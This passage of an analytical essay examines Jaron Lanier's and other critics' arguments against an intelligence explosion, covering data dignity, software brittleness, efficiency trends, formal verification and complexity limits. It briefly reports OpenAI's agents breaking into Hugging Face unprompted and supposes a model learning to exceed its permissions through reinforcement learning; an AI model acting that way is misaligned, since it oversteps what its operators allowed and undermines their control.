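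His book *You Are Not a Gadget* came out the same year. *Human Obsolescence* (2010), an Elon University student's post on the book's second chapter, describes how Lanier compared the singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven.

By 2014 Lanier had worked out the parallel with religion in more detail. Believers expect a threshold, like the end of days, after which a single being soon gains all power. They hold this being in awe and may hope to influence it. Lanier thought people who feared the machines, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, had accepted the same story as people who welcomed them. He also thought this belief had a priesthood. Rulers once told labourers that they were building pyramids for a god, when the benefit went to an elite. Similarly, he argued, people whose work goes into AI systems are now told that they are helping the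 AI, while the money goes to whoever owns the biggest computers.

Lanier has become blunter about the motives of people who believe in AI. In a clip from the podcast Beauty at Work, he says that many people in the field take their ideas about the future from films such as *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* because they have little religion, classical literature or history of science to draw on. Boran (2026) reports in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* that, on the StarTalk podcast in June 2026, Lanier described the typical believer as a highly paid young man who thinks he is the centre of the universe, and so of course thinks he is making God. Lanier admitted that he had been much the same at 20.

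None of this shows that the forecast is wrong. Astronomers also predict an end of days, when the sun will be too hot for anything to live on Earth, and people believe them because they can show their calculations. Colin Hales, a reader whose message Du Pasquier was answering, thought the religious people were the ones hoping that AI would prove impossible. The historian David Noble, cited in The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI*, traced religious hopes for technology back about a thousand years, and much of that technology worked.

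The comparison gives a reason to discount enthusiasm, because a forecaster's confidence is weaker evidence if he badly wants an answer to death. It does not help estimate the returns to research, which do not depend on who measures them.

Lanier had a better argument against confident dates. Some people reply to doubts about AI by pointing out that knowledge is growing exponentially. Lanier answered in 2014 that an accelerating traveller can't know he will arrive soon unless he knows how far he has to go. Nobody knew how the brain represents most kinds of thought, so nobody knew how far AI had to go. He called this sort of overconfidence "premature mystery reduction". Hawkins showed a little of it too, in setting a five-year deadline that he missed.

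But acceleration makes the distance matter less. If computing power doubles every 18 months, and human-level intelligence turns out to be a million times farther away than expected, it arrives only about 30 years late, because 20 doublings multiply computing power by about a million. That delay would make Kurzweil's dates wrong but would not refute the forecast itself. Lanier therefore needs a reason why the acceleration should fail, and he points to the state of software.

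### "There is no A.I."

Lanier argues that AI doesn't exist, and he credits machine translation to the people whose translations it uses. By his 2014 account, researchers tried and failed for three decades to write a compact program that could translate with little more than two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere found that it worked far better to collect an enormous number of real translations and match new documents to them phrase by phrase.

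Slang and current events change daily, so the companies have to keep gathering fresh examples from millions of translators, who mostly don't know about it and whose pay and prospects are declining. Lanier rejects the usual comparison with the makers of buggy whips, whom the car put out of business. Nobody needed buggy whips any more, he argues, whereas the translation service would stop working properly without translators, even though it doesn't pay them. The service's friendly name and face help to hide its reliance on their unpaid work.

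Lanier had worried about hidden authors for some time. According to America magazine, he used *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) to attack the writer Kevin Kelly's idea that there was a moral imperative to merge all the world's books into one. Lanier feared that individual authors would disappear into "a global mush". Companies have since trained language models on a large share of the world's writing, and this training data is closer to Kelly's one book than anything that existed in 2010.

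In Wired's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (2020), Lanier and Glen Weyl, an economist who also worked at Microsoft, responded to the fear that China would win a race to superhuman intelligence because its government could collect more data. They suggested that the West's real weakness might be the idea of AI, a "perilous belief" that leaves out what people do. The linguist Bender (2026) similarly argues that chess programs, translation software, face matching and text generators have little in common, and that calling them all AI is part of how companies sell them.

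ChatGPT gave Lanier a much larger audience for the argument. In *Oy, AI*, an essay for the Jewish magazine Tablet, Lanier (2023) wrote that "there is no AI", only a new kind of collaboration between people that computers make possible. A few months later, *There Is No A.I.*, his essay in The New Yorker, said that there were ways to control the technology, but that people first had to stop mythologising it. NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters, reports that he considers the term "AI" misleading and would like to drop it altogether.

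Lanier's clearest explanation is *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, an essay for USC Annenberg. Suppose someone asks for a watercolour of a cat parachuting while playing a mandolin. Nobody has painted one, but many people have painted cats, parachutes and mandolins, and others have described the pictures, so a network can learn to recognise each. The program starts with random specks and makes a random change, keeping it if the result looks a little more like the request and discarding it if not. After enough rounds, the specks form a picture of the cat with its paws on the strings. Real image generators rely less on chance, because at each step the network calculates which changes will bring the specks closer to a plausible picture. Lanier concludes that the program has found hidden correspondences in what people did, and that it makes more sense to think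 of this as a collaboration than as a creature.

He concedes in the same essay that the two ways of thinking are equivalent from a strictly technical point of view. If so, they lead to the same predictions about what the system will do next, and calling the system a collaboration can't show that it will fail to prove a theorem or design a better version of itself.

Lanier argues that how people think of AI affects how they try to make it safe. If they think of it as a creature, they have to find the right words to persuade it not to hurt them, but it could twist those words as genies twist wishes in the old stories. Thinking of it as a collaboration lets them look for malicious or incompetent contributors and remove the influence of their data. On StarTalk he went further, saying that the industry's problems with security, quality and false answers become manageable once the black box is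 open, because there are only people inside.

This makes sense for some faults. If a model gives bad medical advice because it has read bad medical websites, removing the websites should help. But a model can also invent a court case that no one wrote about, and then there is no author to trace. Reinforcement learning is also a difficulty because it trains a model on its own attempts. If GPT-6.1 Astra learned to exceed its permissions because that helped it finish tasks, no author taught it to. The people responsible would be those who chose the tasks and the scoring, and they don't appear in the data.

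### Data dignity

Lanier's practical proposal is data dignity, which means tracing which people's work influenced an output, then crediting and paying them. In a talk at Berkeley that Podbean summarises, he described working out where each result came from by calculating the relative influence of particular inputs. His model for giving credit is the Talmud, the compilation of Jewish law and commentary. *Jaron Lanier's "Oy, AI"* (Walters, 2025) quotes him describing it as a compound work in which readers can still see who disagreed with whom. He says Wikipedia, by contrast, hides its contributors behind a single voice, for no practical reason that he can see.

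Measuring one person's influence on a model is hard because the obvious test, retraining the model without that person's work, fails when many people contributed the same thing. Suppose 1,000 translators have all posted the same translation of a new slang phrase. Removing one translator's work changes nothing, because 999 copies remain. The test therefore gives none of the 1,000 any credit, though the model couldn't translate the phrase without their work.

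The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a fairer rule in 1953. Each translator gets credit for the improvement they bring, on average, when the translators are added one at a time in random order. Here the first translator added brings all of the improvement, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being first, so each gets a thousandth of the credit. An exact calculation for a real model would mean training it on every possible combination of contributors, which nobody could afford, so any working scheme would have to pay people based on estimates.

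The payments may also be small. If a company set aside $5 billion a year and shared it equally among a billion people whose writing was in its training data, each would get $5. Payments would matter only to people whose work had unusual influence, such as translators of rare languages or the few specialists who write about a disease.

Companies could answer that contributors already benefit from free or cheap services. Lanier has a good reply. A musician who lives from gig to gig earns nothing on a day when she or her child is ill. People are fragile, so they invented savings, property and steady employment, and a free translation doesn't pay the rent in a bad month. But this is an argument for some kind of income, which a tax on AI companies might provide without tracing anybody's influence. Unlike a tax, tracing would give people a reason to keep producing good data.

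### Who wrote the proof

Mathematicians are now arguing about a version of Lanier's question. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Anthropic's practice is the kind Lanier has written against since 2000, because it puts a program where readers expect a person. OpenAI's practice at least names people, in a sense, but they are the people who own the computers. The Leiden Declaration comes closest to his view but probably doesn't go far enough for him. If a model learned from a century of published proofs, the mathematicians who wrote them are among the collaborators, and a byline that names only the person who typed the request leaves them out.

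Human mathematicians also learn from a century of published proofs. They cite the results they rely on directly, but nobody expects them to pay the author of their school algebra textbook. Lanier therefore has to explain why a company should owe more to the people whose work its model learned from. He can say that a mathematician who learns from others still has to earn a living as they do, whereas a company can sell what its model has learned to everyone at once and leave those people with less work. This argument is about money and power, so it would hold equally well if Claude were conscious.

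An author is also normally the person who has to answer for a paper by explaining and correcting it. A program can produce an explanation, but it can't lose its reputation or its job if the explanation is wrong. This is a reason to put a human name on the paper, even if that person contributed little of the mathematics. The theorem is the same whoever is named as its author, and other mathematicians can use it.

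### What would count against an explosion

Lanier's case contains three claims that he tends to make together. The metaphysical claim is that experience is real and computers don't have it. The practical claim is that people who believe in AI build and tolerate worse tools. The political claim is that calling a technology autonomous hides the people responsible for it.

Lanier's metaphysical claim, even if true, wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Good's loop would run just as well if the machine experienced nothing while designing. Chalmers is best known for arguing that no description of the brain's workings explains why experience exists, yet he defended the argument for superintelligence. For his objection to work, Lanier would also need to argue that some intellectual work requires experience. In the manifesto, he wondered whether rational thought involves something that nobody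 has yet described. But he didn't argue that a computer could never do it, and each hard problem that a model solves makes such a limit less likely.

The practical claim, if true, would matter, because researchers who mistake agreeable software for intelligent software will overestimate S and waste effort on the wrong improvements. But people can drop this bad habit, particularly in subjects where a computer can check the answers. Lanier's own view of the tools has also improved. He begins the USC Annenberg essay by saying that AI has made programmers more productive.

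Lanier's political claim is the most persuasive of the three. He wrote in 2000 that "whatever happens will be the responsibility of individual people who do specific things", and that machine autonomy is no different from people abdicating their responsibility. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI decided to run them and what to monitor. Altman agrees with Lanier that people have to start recursive self-improvement when he describes it as a button they haven't fully pressed. The claim counts against the idea that an intelligence explosion is inevitable, but it gives no reason to think that self-improvement would fail if people pursued it. Chalmers had already included a decision to stop among his "defeaters", the conditions that could prevent an explosion.

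Dennett noticed this gap in the manifesto. In a passage of his reply quoted by McCarty (2000) in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, he asked whether Lanier thought the totalists' dream was impossible, or thought people mustn't follow them because they might succeed. He suggested a reading that combines the two, in which the totalists are wrong but people who take them seriously will end up building something else that is evil. Lanier's later work fits this reading well. He said in 2014 that AI would probably be less of a threat if it were real than it is as a fake thing. Dennett's tone was otherwise unfriendly ("Grow up and do some real criticism"). Blume thought that Dennett and the other respondents had haggled over practical details and missed the main point, which was the danger of any theory that claims to explain everything.

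Lanier goes too far when he says that it hardly matters whether an AI is involved. In 2014 he imagined a cheap assassination drone that anyone could print. Teenagers or terrorists might release swarms of them, or a program might take over the printers and do the same. Because people die either way, he concluded that society should worry about controlling the drones and forget about the program. This works because he chose a weapon that everybody already knows about and that teenagers can use as well as a program can. But a system that is better than people at finding weaknesses will find some that nobody was guarding, and calling it a collaboration would not make it less dangerous.

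Lanier's factual claim that translators are still needed is the part of his case that could stop the loop of machine self-improvement. If models always depend on new human work, machines can't improve one another for long without people, and progress can go no faster than people produce new material. That was a good description of translation software in 2014. It fits less well where a model can practise against a rule or an automatic check, as AlphaZero did with chess, although people had written the rules, the program and the scoring.

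## Lanier's argument that faster computers do not bring better software

In his manifesto, Lanier thought that people who forecast a cataclysm had confused real computers with ideal ones, and he asked readers to judge this point apart from everything he had written about experience and faith. Real computers crash and their programs are full of old mistakes, while an ideal computer would run any program perfectly. If software stays that bad, faster chips will not be enough to start Good's loop.

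Lanier had already argued that nobody knew how to write a program clever enough to begin improving itself. Two beliefs he attributed to cybernetic totalists offered ways around that problem. The belief about Darwin suggested that software might evolve by itself, and the one about Moore's law suggested that it might get better because chips did.

### Waiting for software to evolve

Lanier called Darwin's theory the closest thing anyone has to an algorithm for creativity. A program can imitate evolution by randomly changing many copies of a piece of software, keeping the copies that work best and repeating the process, without anyone having to understand the result.

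Lanier enjoyed taking part in this research, but he wrote that more than a decade of it had produced nothing that improved software in general. He also thought evolution, which made excellent feet, claws and fins but not the wheel, was good at optimising and bad at strategy. It proceeds by small changes, so it gets stuck on any design that no small change improves.

Lanier objected even more to the loss of understanding. He wrote that after early AI researchers failed to give computers common sense, many of their successors simply hoped that useful software would evolve, and hardly cared how it might work.

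### Brittleness and old code

Lanier said that software hardly improved as computers got faster, and he called this the "Great Shame of computer science." He had hated the operating system UNIX in the 1970s, and by 2000 the industry's great hope was Linux, which he considered the same system under another name.

He blamed this mainly on brittleness, his word for software's tendency to fail outright after a small error or change. "Software breaks before it bends," he wrote. Most bridges would survive the loss of a bolt, but a program with one wrong character may not run at all. Old code is therefore risky to replace, because other programs depend on its exact behaviour, and programmers build on top of it instead. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of components, since ten components can clash in 45 pairs and 100 components in 4,950.

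Programmers could spare their successors some of this by planning ahead, but planning is slow and expensive. Lanier thought Moore's law made them even less likely to plan, because companies rush out new versions to exploit each generation of chips. If hardware kept improving for another 20 or 30 years and software didn't, he expected "a planet of helpdesks" where almost everyone would work on maintenance.

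Lanier also made a more general argument about layers. Computers and living things both have slow-changing layers that protect faster ones. An operating system, for example, changes more slowly than the programs that run on it. Lanier argued that in every known example, a layer that can change fast can't change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

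Lanier did not claim to have proved that software's problems were permanent. He wrote that, if the forecasts had any credibility, the most important question about humanity's future was whether software is unwieldy because of human error or because of its nature. In Cato Unbound's *Kicking Off the Conversation* (2006), he suggested measuring how much old software was holding people back by how long it took ideas such as Lifestreams, David Gelernter's alternative to computer files, to catch on. He hoped he was being too pessimistic.

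### The index that ran all night

The manifesto's best example is a laptop that Lanier owned in about 1990. A program on it took about an hour to index all his files so that he could search their contents. By 2000 he had a far faster laptop with far more storage, but indexing took all night.

Part of the explanation is that many methods need disproportionately more work as the data grow. Suppose processors become 1,000 times faster while the data grow from a million items to a billion. A method that handles each item once takes as long as it did before. Good sorting methods take about n log n steps for n items, where log n is the number of times n can be halved before it reaches 1. That is about 20 for a million and 30 for a billion, so the work grows 1,500-fold and sorting takes 1.5 times as long. A method that compares every item with every other takes about n² steps, so its work grows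 a million-fold and it takes 1,000 times as long.

| Steps needed for n items | Growth in work | Time for a job that used to take an hour |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000-fold | 1 hour |
| n log n | 1,500-fold | 1.5 hours |
| n² | 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 hours, or about six weeks |

Building an index mostly involves reading and sorting, so the mathematics accounts for perhaps an extra half-hour. Lanier knew there was another problem, which was that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carried data off the disks. If a disk holds 1,000 times as much but the computer can read it only 125 times as fast, a job that took one hour takes eight, even with a better processor. He compared this to travel in Manhattan, which had been faster a century earlier, by horse.

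Engineers have since dealt with this jam. Disks became much faster, and indexing programs began skipping unchanged files, so most people no longer notice them running. But a similar jam could slow an intelligence explosion. Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that millions of automated researchers might still be held back by how well they can divide up their work and recombine it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* outlines this argument.

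### Kurzweil's reply

Lanier wrote *Postscript Re* (2000) after he and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta. He conceded that computers were getting bigger and faster but denied that computer science was improving exponentially as a result. He imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus" who notices that dinosaurs keep getting larger and predicts that their descendants will be able to touch the moon.

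Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, answered that cheaper computing always helps, whereas a larger animal isn't always better off. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", which is being too absorbed in present difficulties to see where one's field is going. He recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing a ten-thousandth of the human genome couldn't believe that anyone would finish the rest within 15 years.

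Kurzweil also disputed that software was getting worse. He invited Lanier to do some real work on a 15-year-old computer. He argued that programs still respond slowly because users keep demanding new functions, which use up each gain in speed. He also argued that complex software need not be brittle, citing programs that landed aircraft and monitored patients in critical care with very few failures. He knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software.

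He said that in 1985, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program that knew 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program knew 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. He also said that three or four of his own programmers could do in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more at least a year 25 years earlier. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, while computing power per dollar doubled about every year.

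The estimate fits his example fairly well. A dozen people working for a year do 12 times as much work as four people working for three months, and a twelvefold gain over 25 years means doubling about every seven years. But it also supports Lanier's complaint. Over 30 years, doubling every six years makes programmers 32 times as productive, while doubling every year makes hardware about a billion times better. The speech programs don't resolve the disagreement, because the later one also ran on a much faster machine.

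Kurzweil allowed for software to lag behind hardware when he set his dates. He expected $1,000 of computing to match the brain's capacity by 2020, but he thought the software would take until about 2030 and the singularity would come around 2040 or 2050.

Lanier had complained that surprisingly few essential algorithms have overheads that grow only in proportion to the data. Kurzweil replied that the brain thinks in real time although its connections are at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits. It does so by doing an enormous number of things at once, he argued, and engineers could copy its methods. This is a good answer up to the human level, but it doesn't show that the same methods would work well in a mind a thousand times larger, the sort that Good's loop is supposed to produce.

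Lanier had accused the forecasters of expecting intelligent software to turn up somehow. Kurzweil's main answer was a plan to copy the brain, which he complained Lanier had ignored. Researchers would scan the brain, model each region and run the models as software. Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound, and his program could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier speech recognisers could not do. Kurzweil called it conservative to expect models of all the several hundred regions within 30 years. He thought each region was organised differently, so his plan was much more work than Hawkins's, which requires engineers to understand one circuit and copy it.

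Kurzweil also argued that intelligent software need not be enormously complicated. He estimated that the human genome contains only 23 million bytes of information once the repetition is removed, which was less than Microsoft Word. Describing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about a million times as much information, so the genome can't list them and must instead specify a process in which partly random wiring organises itself through experience. Programmers could do something similar with neural networks and other self-organising methods, making software more complex without making it more brittle.

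That last argument has held up better than the plan, because today's language models came from fairly short training programs rather than from models of the brain's regions.

### Programs that nobody wrote

Some of Lanier's colleagues imagined that a neural network running on Linux might grow so large and fast, thanks to Moore's law, that it would have a moment of insight and rewrite its own operating system. Lanier dismissed this possibility because of his argument about layers. The network could change quickly, so it presumably couldn't change much.

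Neural networks have turned out to be an exception. Since about 2017 most language models have kept the same basic design, the transformer, and developers mostly train them on computers that run Linux, so these slow layers have changed relatively little. Yet new parameters in much the same design were enough to produce programs that can translate, write software and prove theorems without anyone coding those abilities by hand. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems.

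Learning succeeded where evolving software had disappointed because it gets far more information from each attempt. Evolution makes a random change and tests only whether the result is better. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, calculates which way to adjust every parameter at once, even if there are a billion, using about three times as much computation as running the network. The poor record of evolved software was therefore a bad guide to what learned software could do.

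Faster computers do improve this kind of software. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes greater computing power as "fundamentally what allows AI capabilities to advance", though it also describes better algorithms and data as important. Lanier had assumed that people would write programs and hardware would only run them, but with machine learning the hardware also does much of the work of making the program.

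Learned programs are less brittle in that they can tolerate some error in their parameters. Lanier complained that software demands perfection "in a universe that prefers statistics", and a neural network is statistical. Engineers routinely store each parameter with 4 bits instead of 16, which introduces an error into nearly every one, and the network usually works almost as well. But small changes to the input can still make a network fail. In a 2014 experiment, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and an image network became almost certain that it showed a gibbon.

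Lanier's complaint about understanding holds up much better. The people who train these models can explain every line of the training program but only a little of what the finished network does. Engineers now practice the kind of craft he feared, though it produces much better software than he expected.

### How fast software has improved

Testing Lanier's claim directly requires separating better software from faster chips. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition by measuring how much computation it took to train a network to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, while Moore's law would have made the same training only about 11 times cheaper over that period. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given accuracy had halved about every eight months since 2012.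 That is nine times as fast as the six-year doubling Kurzweil had cited in software's defence.

Using a trained model has also become cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

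Roodman and Bye put this at six times the pace at which computing has become cheaper. Since both falls compound, computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, leaving a factor of about 8.5 for everything else. Some of that is better software, including small models trained to imitate large ones. Some may be competition. The price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for an ability no rival has yet.

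Two readers raised further doubts in the comments. Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the fall. Mira argued that a test score leaves out much of the cost of real work, such as repeated attempts, checking and final human approval, and expected that cost to fall much more slowly. Estimates also vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another.

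None of these figures directly measures S, the quality of AI software in the growth model, because reaching an old score with fewer resources doesn't raise the score. But the figures would be very hard to explain if software were hardly improving.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Lanier wrote that getting computers to do complex tasks "in a reliable but modifiable way, without crashes or security breaches" is essentially impossible, and that people can only approximate it at great expense.

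Formal verification has long been a way to get such reliability. Someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a computer checks every step. This was as expensive as Lanier said. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, and Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the method had been too expensive for almost everyone.

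Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change this. A model may write an invalid proof, but this hardly matters because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem showed that the approach works on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs rely on.

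The libraries already had automatic tests that feed them vast numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. Such tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, since even a 16-byte input can take more than 10³⁸ values. The project turned each test into a mathematical statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the test program crash with a memory error, which Claude then had to prove. The proofs total about 180 million lines, by the count of the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), or roughly 600,000 lines for a typical test program of 18,000 machine instructions. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared corrections.

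Those bugs support Lanier's low opinion of existing software, as does Anthropic's own description of most software as "riddled with bugs". But the proofs show that crashes and memory errors, at least, are avoidable. They don't show that software is correct in general, since a library that displays documents could pass all these proofs and still display the wrong page. To rule that out, someone has to state precisely what the right page is. Claude did prove something of this kind for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a method of compressing data, but zlib has a published specification, and most software doesn't.

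Lanier also wanted software to be modifiable. Changing a verified program can invalidate its proof, and repairing the proof used to take an expert months. If a model can do the repair, programmers have much less reason to leave bad code alone.

### Problems that stay hard

Lanier wrote that some problems have overheads that grow faster than Moore's law can compensate for. This objection has become stronger since 2000, because mathematicians have proved more about which problems these are.

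Suppose someone has to divide 100 people between two rooms to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide them, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need 20 billion years to try them all. A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only ten more people in the same time, because each extra person doubles the number of divisions.

This problem, called Max Cut, is NP-hard. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. So if P differs from NP, as most experts believe, no fast method finds the best division every time.

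An approximate answer might be good enough, and a method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many enemies as the best possible division would. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that nobody can improve on that guarantee, or on similar ones for many other problems, without solving an NP-hard problem. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture. She found the paper with the proof impossible to read without AI help, and noted that it also proves the limits for Max Cut directly. So if P differs from NP, no machine, however intelligent, will ever have a fast method that guarantees even 88 per cent.

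The condition still matters, because P ≠ NP remained unproved in late November. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) was 96 per cent confident that it is true. He had lowered his confidence from 97 to 95 per cent in October, after AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture that many other hardness results assume. He raised it again after both companies proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. That result needs no unproved assumption. It means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity derived from a square grid of numbers, eventually outgrows any fixed power of the grid's size.

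Results like these describe what happens as problems grow without limit, which may be far from practice. The refuted hypothesis was that a basic problem in logic, finding values that satisfy a list of constraints, takes exponentially long in the worst case. OpenAI's method beats exponential time, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it still tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method, with the main ideas supplied by GPT-6.2 Astra, for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points in time proportional to the size of the input. The method settled a question that had been open for decades, but the previous one was already so close to that speed that the difference would hardly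 matter on any real network.

Hardness results also concern the worst case, and real problems are often much easier. Finding the shortest route through a set of places is NP-hard too, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest.

A superintelligence would therefore face limits on particular tasks, and could not guarantee the best timetable for every school or the best layout for every chip. But people face the same limits, so the theorems don't rule out a machine that is far better than people at scheduling or chip design. Good's loop also requires each machine to find only a better successor, not the best possible one. If finding a better one became harder at every step, r would fall, but no theorem shows that this happens.

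Training a neural network is an example. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network of three units can fit a given set of training examples perfectly. Developers now train networks with many billions of parameters because they only need parameters that work well, not the best ones.

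## Other critics who argue from the nature of intelligence

Theorems about hard problems do not rule out machines that are far better than people at most things. Several other critics doubt that the idea of such a machine makes sense, or that a mind could become that capable by improving itself. They share some premises with Hawkins and others with Lanier, and a few have changed their views as AI systems improved.

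### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Good's argument assumes that one mind can surpass another at everything. Kevin Kelly, the writer whose idea of merging all books into one was attacked by Lanier, thinks minds can't be ranked this way. In his 2017 Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

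He adds an engineer's rule that no design can be best at everything. A mind that did every job would be worse at each than a specialist, like a Swiss army knife. He therefore expects hundreds of new kinds of mind, none of them general. Hawkins similarly forecasts many machines but no godlike one. Like Lanier, he compares belief in the singularity to a religion, but he is willing to call the machines minds.

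Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, and Gordon Moore, who formulated Moore's law, both rejected the singularity in the 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum* that carried Hawkins's statement. Pinker wrote that being able to picture a future is no evidence for it, since the domed cities and jetpacks predicted in his childhood had never arrived, and that processing power alone does not solve problems. Moore said he didn't know why he was sceptical, but that evolution had given people much more than intellect, including hands, and he couldn't see machines matching all of it even if they became cleverer than people. This doesn't rebut Good's loop, because designing a better AI program doesn't require hands.

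*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) makes Kelly's point more carefully. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argues that reducing this to one number is arbitrary. Suppose one system scores 90 for programming and 40 for judgement, while another scores 60 for both. If the skills count equally, the first system averages 65 and the second 60. If judgement counts double, the first averages 57 and the second still averages 60. Nothing about the systems shows which weighting is right. But a third system that scores 95 and 70 beats both on any weighting, so one system can still be called smarter than another if it is better at every skill.

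The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast "AI 2027", relies on comparisons of this kind. In September 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He restated his view that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment, which is also Hawkins's argument from experience.

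Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his case needs no more philosophy than that. He also cited studies in which the mental abilities of rats, primates and people rise and fall together, and argued that the same is true of AI models, since those that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets. These correlations make Kelly's trade-offs look weaker than he supposed, at least so far. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, suggests that this is because the constraints on evolved minds need not apply to machines. A brain that devotes more tissue to one skill has less for the others, whereas a company can buy more chips to expand a machine's capacity.

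Even if Kelly is right about the dimensions of intelligence, the self-improvement loop needs machines that beat people only at improving AI. People who worry about the loop now tend to make this argument. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. Kelly's own comparison with physical machines supports their argument. He notes that the Industrial Revolution happened even though no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task.

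Kelly also found no evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially by any measure. When he asked Kurzweil for some, Kurzweil answered that AI improves one level at a time and that each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion, but whether it is depends on the units used to measure intelligence. Kelly likens the usual picture of intelligence to loudness in decibels, and a sound that gains ten decibels a minute also grows tenfold in power every minute. At least one measure, the time horizon, now doubles at fairly regular intervals, which is the kind of evidence Kelly wanted. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

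In a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, creator of the widely used deep-learning library Keras, went further than Kelly and denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem.

Yudkowsky answered with coin flips in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the research institute he co-founded. An old rule of Laplace's estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

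(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After four heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives five chances in six that the next flip will be heads. If every sequence of flips were equally likely, the first four flips would provide no information about the fifth, and the rule would do no better than guessing. But in a world with biased coins, its estimate gets close to any coin's bias within a few hundred flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance does slightly better on a coin with that bias and badly on most others. A person is more general than either rule and will notice that heads-tails-tails keeps repeating, while Laplace's rule only estimates that a third of the flips are heads. The theorem is true, but it averages over worlds without patterns, where nobody has to solve problems.

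### Minds and their surroundings

Chollet argued mainly that a mind gets most of its ability from its body, its surroundings and its culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week on the seabed. Children who grow up outside human society do not learn to speak. Someone with Einstein's potential born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and a language of perhaps 5,000 words. If brains mattered most, people with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power, but most of them do not.

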